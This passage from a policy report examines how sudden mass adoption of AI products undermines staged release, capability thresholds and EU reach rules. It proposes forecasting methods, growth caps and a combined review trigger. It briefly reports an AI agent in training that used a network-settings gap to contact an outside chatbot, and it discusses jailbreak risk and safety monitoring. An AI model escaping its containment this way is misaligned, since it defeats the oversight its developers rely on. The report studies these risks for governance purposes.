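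The two sides still disagree about whether AI will shorten the slow part. If agents can learn a firm's procedures and rewrite its software, reorganising will take less human effort. Codex's rapid growth in legal departments fits this view, but lawyers can use the tool without their firms changing how they work. Agents also can't remove delays caused by regulation or customers' reluctance.

### A forecasting procedure

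A developer can make a useful forecast without knowing which products will surge. The steps below do not require the Bass model, although it can help with the last one.

**1. Forecast a distribution with a heavy upper tail.** Suppose a developer thinks a new product will probably have 50,000 users in its first month, but allows for much larger audiences:

| Users | Probability | Contribution to the average |
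|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 70% | 35,000 |
| 500,000 | 20% | 100,000 |
| 5 million | 8% | 400,000 |
| 50 million | 2% | 1 million |

The average is about 1.5 million users, and roughly two thirds of that comes from an outcome with a 2% chance. If an effect reaches 0.15% of users, the most likely number of people affected is 75, while the average is 2,300. These probabilities are invented. A developer could base its own on how far its past forecasts missed, provided it includes every launch, not just the memorable ones.

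**2. Make a separate forecast for each planned change in packaging.** Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which state how an outcome would change under different decisions. Suppose a company expects 200,000 users if it charges $20 a month and 5 million if the product is free. If there is a 25% chance that it will drop the fee, the weighted average is 1.4 million users, seven times the forecast for the current plan. The safety team needs to know about the possible price change, which may appear only in the sales team's plans. The forecasts should also cover changes that outsiders could make, such as putting the model into a messaging app.

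**3. The developer should test the product with strangers** and count how many come back without a reminder. Small tests leave a lot of doubt. Five daily users among 50 testers, as in ChatGPT's trial, could mean a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. With 1,000 testers and the same 10% share, the range would be about 8% to 12%. Even a large test measures only how many people keep using a product after trying it, so the developer still has to estimate how many will try it.

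**4. The developer should update the forecast every day after launch.** If the number of users doubles every two days, a week-old count is too low by a factor of about 11. *Extending Bass for Improved New Product Forecasting at Intel* describes how Intel reduced its forecast errors by updating a version of the Bass model with early indicators of demand. For an AI product, these indicators might include sign-ups, the share of users who return and requests that the servers refuse. In the first weeks, the forecast should include several possible ceilings on the number of users, because products A and B looked alike for a month.

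Forecasts for mature products need updating too. Between February and July 2026, ChatGPT gained about 20 million weekly users a month. It then added 200 million in two months and had 1.2 billion by 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). A forecast that extended the earlier trend to that date would have been about 12% too low.

The developer should re-estimate the rate of each effect at the same time, since people who join during a surge may use the product differently from those who tested it. It should also count complaints from non-users separately, because they won't appear in the product's usage data.

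## What surprise adoption does to staged release

Even a developer that updates its forecast every day may discover a fault only after a million people have started using the system. Staged release is supposed to prevent this by having the developer make the system available in steps and look for problems before taking the next one. The method works only if each step reaches about as many people as the developer expects.

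### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI used staged release for GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI published four versions over nine months. The smallest, in February, had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to learn from each one before releasing the next.

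Between release stages, OpenAI's staff watched online forums where people had organised disinformation campaigns and hate movements. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could miss governments and skilled criminals. It also worked with four outside research groups, which studied whether GPT-2's text deceived readers, how extremists might use the model, how to detect its output and what biases it had.

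These stages limited the size of the model, but anyone could download each version as soon as it came out. The number of users stayed low because running GPT-2 took some programming skill. Outside developers soon made it easier to use by building bots that brought it to Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse such a model, and called this a "substantial threat" whose timing was hard to predict. OpenAI had thus identified the problem of sudden adoption three years before ChatGPT.

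### Availability and access

Irene Solaiman, the report's lead author, later arranged the ways of releasing a model on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It has six levels:

1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, such as a web page where people can try the model
4. access through an API
5. a downloadable model
6. fully open, including training data and code

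Developers generally have less control over more open releases. Stability AI, for example, first offered its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights (the model's parameters) later. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, which ended the hosted-only stage early.

A model's level on this scale is a poor guide to how many people will use it. ChatGPT moved OpenAI's technology from an API to a web page, which is one level less open, but the technology's audience grew enormously.

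*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates whether a model is available from whether people can use it in practice. Practical access depends on resources such as money and chips, on technical usability, and on whether the model does something useful for the user. The first two correspond roughly to friction. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at full precision with its longest inputs took 12 chips costing about $25,000 each, or about $300,000 in total. GPT-4 was easier to use even though its weights were secret, because people only had to type a question.

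### How large a stage should be

Each stage of a release has to be large enough to reveal a fault and small enough to limit the harm. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000. A stage of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. A stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance, and includes three affected people on average. If a million people start using the release instead, the fault affects about 100 of them, perhaps before anyone has investigated the first complaint.

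Most of OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to attract 10,000 to 50,000 users, which would have been a reasonable size for such a stage. OpenAI called the release a research preview, but anyone could join, so the number of users had no upper limit.

Restricting who can join does not reliably keep the number of users low. Niantic first released Pokémon Go in only two countries, and demand still exceeded its expectations within 15 minutes.

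A change in packaging can skip the stages. X put a Grok editing button on every picture without starting with a small group. Outside developers can also add a stage that the model's maker never planned, as happened when OpenClaw gave existing models access to people's email and files on a schedule that no model company had set.

### Learning from real use

The main argument for releasing early and often, which OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, is that society can learn some things about a system only from real use. GPT-2 supports this argument, since OpenAI found little of the misuse it had feared, and outside developers turned the model into tools for completing code and correcting grammar. ChatGPT supports it too, because 50 testers had given OpenAI little idea of what millions of users would do with a chatbot.

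Some effects appear only at a large scale. The craze for using Grok to undress people in photos spread because users saw each other's requests, and a private trial with a few hundred people would probably not have produced it. More testing before launch therefore can't replace real use.

But the case for learning from real use doesn't justify unlimited growth, because learning takes time. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI had about three months between versions of GPT-2, but Grok's account posted 4.4 million images in nine days. X introduced its more effective restriction 16 days after use took off.

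The harm depends on how quickly use grows compared with how quickly the developer reacts. If use doubles every *T* days and the developer takes *D* days to find and fix a fault, use grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) in the meantime. With a reaction time of 14 days:

- doubling every 30 days gives 1.4 times as much use
- doubling every 7 days gives 4 times as much
- doubling every 2 days gives 128 times as much

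Few products could sustain the last rate for two weeks, but even a few days at that rate can overwhelm a team that planned for the first one.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did within weeks for ChatGPT's wordy answers. This is a good defence of iterative deployment when faults are mild, because a surge in users brings in more reports and people lose little while they wait for a fix. It is a much weaker defence when the developer cannot undo the harm, such as when other people have already saved a sexualised image.

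### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a leading developer now stages a release. In August 2026 the company slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack capabilities. It voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

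On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted users such as security specialists. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get it "in the coming days". *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rollout to Business and Pro customers began a day later.

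One day is long enough to catch a crash or an obvious security hole, but not to study how people use a model. The next stage was also far larger. By December, OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users and business seats, so nearly that many people may have had access in the second stage, although not all would have tried Astra.

OpenAI kept tighter control of the most dangerous uses. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that advanced cybersecurity work would be opened first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. In tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by a factor of 4.8, from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts grew in proportion to users, an audience five times as large would cancel out the gain. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has other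 safeguards and the number of attackers may not grow in step with ordinary users.

A surge could also strain the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". Monitoring takes more computing power as use grows. If chips ran short, OpenAI would have to turn users away, slow the service or monitor less.

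### Reviews before release

OpenAI also divides the time before release into stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, use by staff and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes what changes at each stage:

- **Research:** The model runs in isolation from the internet, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring.
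- **Staff use:** Employees use the model for real work. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour.
- **Release:** OpenAI runs further tests, sends its most capable models to outside testers and reviews the warnings that came up during staff use.

Staff use is the only stage at which OpenAI knows roughly how many people it is exposing to the model. But its employees use its models far more heavily than its customers do, so this stage shows more about what the model does than about how the public will respond. The reviews assess the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a maximum number of users that an approval covers.

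According to an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, a US executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Early access could reveal a dangerous capability, but it would not help much with surprise adoption. Grok's button and OpenClaw involved no new leading model, and officials who tried ChatGPT for a month before its release would have seen a slightly better version of something developers could already buy.

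| Practice | Limits who has access? | Limits how many? | Limits how fast use grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's first day | Yes, selected organisations | Yes, indirectly | For one day |
| Astra's wider release | Yes, paying customers | Only through price | Only through limits on each customer |
| OpenAI's internal reviews | Yes, until release | Yes, until release | No |
| US government access | Yes, until release | No | No, it can only delay the start |

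All four practices are much better at controlling who gets a model first than at controlling what happens once it is on general sale.

### Caps and growth limits

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of users. An invitation system does so only if the developer also limits invitations. Sora's app was invitation-only and still had more than a million downloads in a few days.

A cap on accounts can also miss people who use a model through someone else's product, because one account may serve thousands of them. Limits on use work better when the product runs on its maker's account. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* describes such limits, which cap how many requests and how much text each customer can send and are higher for some customers. But OpenClaw's users mostly connected their own accounts, so each could stay within the limit while total use soared. To slow that kind of surge, a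 model company would have to track and limit traffic from the program as a whole.

A growth limit keeps the audience from expanding faster than the developer can respond. If a developer needs 14 days to find and fix a fault, and will accept use doubling in that time, daily growth can be capped at a factor of 2^(1/14), or about 5%. A product that started with 10,000 users could then reach a million after 93 days and 100 million after about six months.

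Under that limit, ChatGPT would have had about 200,000 users after two months instead of roughly 30 million. But ChatGPT took about a year to reach 100 million weekly users, so the limit could have stopped mattering well before then. It would mainly have hurt people who wanted to use ChatGPT in its first months, and OpenAI if those people had lost interest or found an alternative. Most products never grow as fast as ChatGPT did, so a limit like this would do their makers little harm.

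### Defaults and pause rules

Developers can also leave a new feature off until someone turns it on. OpenAI did this for Astra's large corporate customers, whose administrators had to enable it. Defaults strongly affect use, as the GPT-5 router showed. The drawback is that people who would benefit from the feature may never find it. A default helps non-users only if they control it. For example, X could have left picture editing off until the person who posted a picture allowed it.

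A pause rule commits the developer to stopping growth at a point set in advance. For example, the developer could stop accepting new users when the audience reaches five times the number its safety team prepared for, and resume after rechecking the rate of harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of large training run. A similar document for a launch could state how many users the evidence covers.

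The developer should write the rule before launch because a surge gives it strong reasons to continue the rollout. X celebrated record engagement the same week Grok's images were spreading. The rule also has to cover every route to the feature. X put public requests behind a paywall but left the editing button free.

Pausing sign-ups is a fairly mild step because existing users keep their access. Developers can therefore reasonably set the trigger low and accept some false alarms.

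### Turning a release off

*Rollback* means withdrawing a feature or returning users to an earlier version. OpenAI has a well-designed system for stopping its research models. 日本時事新聞 reports that this central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that run the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. Output also stops if the control system itself fails.

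Deciding to withdraw a product may take much longer than switching it off. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. A faster switch would have saved little of that time. A rehearsal before launch should therefore check not only whether the switch works, but also who has the authority to withdraw the product and what evidence they need.

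A public product is harder to withdraw than a research job because customers come to depend on it. OpenAI's developer page lists only one version of GPT-6 Astra, so withdrawing it would have meant moving customers to an older, weaker model, which could break software they had built around Astra. Rollback also can't undo downloads of a model or recall what it has already produced.

### Fairness, lost learning and competition

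Every limit on a release gives some people a useful tool before others. This can be deliberate in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities. It is harder to justify giving early access to whoever pays most, as happened when Astra went to subscribers on $100 or $200 a month plans before those on cheaper ones.

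Selecting early users also limits what the developer learns. *Beyond Release* warns that choosing people by their expertise may leave out contributors nobody thought of. Daybreak's organisations could teach OpenAI a lot about how Astra handles security work, but very little about how it would answer a distressed teenager. A lottery among people who want access would be fairer than a high price and would give the developer a more representative group of users, but it would be a bad way to distribute dangerous cyber capabilities.

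*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. The board would also protect outside auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But its decisions would take time, and it could not oversee a wrapper it did not know about.

Competition makes all these limits harder to keep. During GPT-2's nine-month release, a group of students published a similar model, partly to show that others could do it. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the week Astra launched, so customers whom OpenAI turned away could have gone elsewhere. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's safety rules let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk does not increase.

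Still, a developer can be cautious without losing its lead. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and could still present it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. But that delay came before launch. Closing sign-ups during a surge would be a harder decision, because the company could see how many customers it was turning away.

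## What surprise adoption does to capability-based safety commitments

AI developers' most serious safety commitments depend on what a model can do, not on how many people use it. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. Repackaging a model can multiply its users without bringing it closer to such a threshold, so a surge in use may not lead to a review.

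### How a threshold works

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works in four steps:

1. OpenAI names a danger. It tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.
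2. Staff test the model before release. They use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.
3. A group of OpenAI's leaders decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level.
4. A High model needs strong enough safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

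GPT-6 Astra went through these steps in 2026. OpenAI slowed the model's development in August because of the tests described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model to do so. "With the right tools and access", Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

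Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has similar steps, plus a lower set of levels for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now looser than the original. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The current edition of Anthropic's safety commitments took effect in July 2026. Google's dates from April 2026, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) found that it was still the newest in late September. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but no replacement appears to be public.

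### When each company reassesses a model

OpenAI has the broadest rule for a model that stays the same while its packaging changes. It covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as "significant new features". But the rule applies only if the change makes the earlier assessment "no longer reasonably applicable" and the system could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address.

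Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. A new button or a lower price does not meet that condition. Google promises to keep monitoring its models after release, but it sets no number of users that would prompt a new assessment.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It has a similar rule for risky models that only its staff use. If it added tools or widened access to an existing model, the analysis of those changes would have to wait for the next regular report.

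All three companies already take scale into account in places. Google may skip a full assessment when only a few trusted testers get a model. For models that have reached one of its capability levels, it also considers "the scope of the deployment" when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It deems models below those levels acceptable however many people use them. OpenAI requires extra protection when its own staff use a model with High cyber capability at large scale.

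Anthropic heads its table of dangers "Capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Wider use could therefore help an existing model reach that threshold. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later in governments.

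OpenAI has a second document, written to comply with European and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it requires updates if "new integrations raise risk", which would be the most direct rule about packaging at any of the three companies. Blockport's brief summary leaves unclear whether an outsider's integration would count.

### Would the three surges have triggered a review?

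None of these policies existed when ChatGPT came out, and none bound xAI, but applying them to the earlier surges is still a useful test of what they would catch.

| Surge | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules | Google's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's chat window | Next regular report | Probably a test, which it would have passed | A quick check, probably no full assessment |
| Grok's edit button | Next regular report | No | No |
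| OpenClaw | Next regular report | Only if staff decided to update their tests | Only if monitoring raised a concern |

OpenAI would probably have had to test ChatGPT as a new release of a leading model. But it normally requires no extra safeguards when it fine-tunes a model below the High level, as GPT-3.5 almost certainly was. ChatGPT would have passed, and rightly, because it could not have given much help with a biological weapon. The test would not have prepared the company for a million users instead of 100,000 or fewer.

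OpenAI's rule would not have applied to the edit button on every picture on X, even though the button sounds like a "significant new feature". Editing photographs brings a model no closer to a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. Google also has a level for harmful manipulation, but it concerns models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior", not models that undress people in pictures.

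OpenClaw, a wrapper built outside the companies that develop the models, is the hardest case because it gave models access to email, files and the command line without any decision by those companies. OpenAI's rule covers OpenAI's own releases. The company also promises to watch for better ways of getting results from its models and to "reassess our evaluations as needed", which leaves the timing to its staff. Google tries to anticipate wrappers by testing its models with the kind of software that others are likely to build around them.

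Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when OpenClaw took off in January 2026, called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and agent software had accumulated. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those improvements, so a sudden success like OpenClaw would not have brought the assessment forward. The current edition has no such rule, although its regular reports come at least every six months.

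According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety work could catch up. Sudden mass adoption could still happen during such a pause, because a company or an outside programmer can put an existing model in front of many more people.

### Harms that add up and harms that need one person

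The companies could fairly reply that they designed their thresholds for a different kind of harm. Bad answers to distressed users and sexualised pictures of strangers become more common as use grows, but a biological attack may need only one capable person. A model that could help with such an attack is dangerous even if it has only a thousand users, so testing it before release makes more sense than counting users afterwards, when the attack may already have happened.

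The companies have other rules for lesser harms. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and Google points to its general AI principles. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through rules on what its models and customers may do. A longer list of dangers could also distract staff from the worst ones.

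But the two kinds of harm are not as distinct as this suggests. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so an average loss of about $170 per user would total $200 billion. OpenAI would probably still not track this danger, because it also requires the damage to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and small losses that build up over a year are usually neither.

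Anthropic has also tied the risk of catastrophic misuse to the number of users. In 2025 it decided that its safeguards against weapons misuse did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the threat involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", most likely through a *jailbreak* (a method of getting round a model's refusals). Theft by a few insiders would add little to that risk.

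### More users mean more attempts

Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with a model's help. If users' outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* users causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. The last column of the table does not assume independence.

| Users | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one, if independent | Chance of at least one, if all depend on one jailbreak |
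|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 10% |

If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident, the risk of at least one incident is 9.5% with 100,000 users and 63% with a million. The forecast for ChatGPT's first week was too low by roughly the same factor of ten. Safeguards that are adequate for a small release can therefore be badly inadequate for a large one. To keep the risk at 1%, a developer could accept a one-in-a-million chance per user with about 10,000 users, but would need to reduce it to about one in a billion with 10 million users.

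Independence is a strong assumption, because all users face the same safeguards. The last column is based on a 10% chance that somebody publishes a working jailbreak. If somebody does, each user's chance of success is ten in a million, and otherwise it is zero. The average is still one in a million, but the overall risk cannot exceed 10%, however many people use the model. More users would then hardly change the chance of at least one catastrophe, but would greatly increase the expected number. With 10 million users and a working jailbreak, there would be about 100 catastrophes.

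The number of dangerous users may also grow more slowly than the total. Someone determined to build a weapon will put up with a tool made for programmers, so the most dangerous users may be among a model's first. A free chat window would then mainly add people who want recipes or homework help. But Anthropic and OpenAI both define one of their weapons thresholds by the help a model gives to people with only basic technical training, and easier access could bring in more of those people.

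A surge in users probably increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, but less than proportionally. The increase matters only for models that could give serious help with such misuse, which plausibly includes a model like Astra but probably not GPT-3.5.

### What tools add to a trained model

Packaging can also make a model more capable in practice. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews evidence on techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it better, or building software that lets it plan and check its work. For each technique, the paper estimates how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement in test scores.

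Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic carried out a full assessment when a model's test performance improved as much as it would with four times the training compute. By this rough comparison, a single good tool could improve performance as much as a new model that required reassessment.

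The estimates come from published results, not new experiments, and each technique helps with some tasks much more than others. Developers have since trained their models to use tools, so another tool may now add less. If a company's testers already used equally good tools, a new wrapper would not take the model beyond what they had measured. OpenClaw combined parts that programmers already had, so it probably expanded what ordinary users could do much more than what expert testers could do.

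Testers cannot try tools that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do in real use. A test result gives less reassurance as it ages, particularly if a popular wrapper has appeared since the test.

### European rules that count users and new functions

Most laws on advanced AI share the companies' focus on models. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with the strictest tier of the EU's AI Act, treat a model as something officials can review at set points in its development. The newest American proposals would regulate how fast developers improve their models, but would not limit how fast the public adopts them.

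The AI Act includes a *reach threshold*, a number of users at which duties begin or regulators start to pay attention. The Act puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can add other models after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, test results, available tools and number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

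Annex XIII therefore covers both tools and reach, the two things that packaging changes. OpenAI probably used fewer than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model behind ChatGPT in 2022, but the Commission could have pointed to ChatGPT's popularity. However, gathering the evidence and making a decision would take the Commission far longer than the five days ChatGPT took to gain a million users.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a firmer line. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. But the law uses an average over six months. If a service jumps from 10 million monthly users to 60 million and stays there, its average develops as follows:

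- after one month: 18 million
- after two months: 27 million
- after three months: 35 million
- after four months: 43 million
- after five months: 52 million

The service crosses the threshold only in the fifth month. It has to publish its count only twice a year, and the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies it of its new status. The first duty would therefore take effect at least nine months after the surge, whereas Grok's account posted its 4.4 million images in nine days.

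The Act's rule on new functions is much better suited to surges. It requires platforms above the threshold to assess risky functions before launch, even if there is no new model and no growth in users. X was already above the threshold in December 2025, so the rule could have required it to assess the edit button before turning it on.

The Commission opened a case more than ten months ago on whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and has not yet decided it. Vergnolle found that X's annual reports left Grok out, which suggests that X did not. The law had the right trigger but depended on X to apply it.

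X might also have missed the main problem if it had reviewed only the button, since most of the public images came from tagged replies, which had existed for months. It would have needed to review everything Grok could do on the platform.

### A combined trigger

Capability thresholds miss surges in the use of existing models, reach thresholds trigger late and miss small groups of dangerous users, and function rules miss wrappers and older features that suddenly become popular. A developer could combine all three kinds of rule and start a review when any of four things happens. The numbers are only examples.

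| What changes | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests put a model near a threshold | Full assessment, as now |
| Function | The developer adds tools, removes a fee or lets the model act on other people's content | Short review before launch |
| Reach | Users or outputs reach five times the number the last review covered | New review within two days |
| Outside software | One outside program supplies 5% of a model's traffic | Tests of the model with that program |

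The reach trigger avoids most of the delay in the European rules because the developer would use its own daily counts instead of a six-month average. The developer should also use the upper end of its forecast, so that a release likely to pass the limit in its first week gets the larger review before launch. If the count still rises too fast, a growth limit could hold it down until the review is finished.

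If OpenAI had reviewed ChatGPT for 100,000 users, it would have had to start a new review at 500,000, which ChatGPT reached within five days of launch. Grok's account was posting about 16,000 images a day before Christmas, so the same fivefold limit would have been 80,000 a day. It passed that on 29 or 30 December, just before the number climbed to 490,000 a day. OpenClaw's share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.8% to 13% by mid-February, so a model company that saw the same pattern would have begun testing in the first half of that month.

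The reach trigger also depends less on judgement. It is much harder for a company to dispute whether a feature has 500,000 users than whether it is "significant". The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and OpenAI leaves unclear cases to its own safety group. An outside auditor could check a user count much more easily than either company's internal judgements.

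These triggers would take staff time. Suppose a company makes 100 relevant changes a year, each short review takes two working days, and ten of them lead to full reviews of 60 days each. That comes to 800 working days a year, or about four full-time employees. A large AI company can easily afford this, but delaying 100 launches may cost it more than the salaries.

Too many reviews can also make each one worse. Anthropic once required a full assessment every three months, but extended the interval to six because staff were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. A combined trigger would have the same problem if most of its alarms were false, and they probably would be, since surges are rare. Short first reviews would help if staff kept taking them seriously.

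A review might also call for more monitoring, which takes a lot of computing power during a surge. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that share stayed the same while use grew tenfold, monitoring alone would need twice as much computing power as the whole service used before the surge.

Companies could also evade the rules, for example by splitting a large change into several small ones. To measure traffic from outside programs, they would have to identify which software their customers use. This would raise privacy concerns, and a company could use the information to copy or block a competitor's product.

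Competition is another obstacle. Anthropic gave up some of its unconditional commitments partly because rivals with weaker protections might move ahead. A two-day review is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, so a company could more easily keep this promise even if its rivals didn't make it. But the promise would bind only the companies that made it. Steinberger had no model of his own, no safety team and no count of his users, so nobody could have run such a review for OpenClaw.
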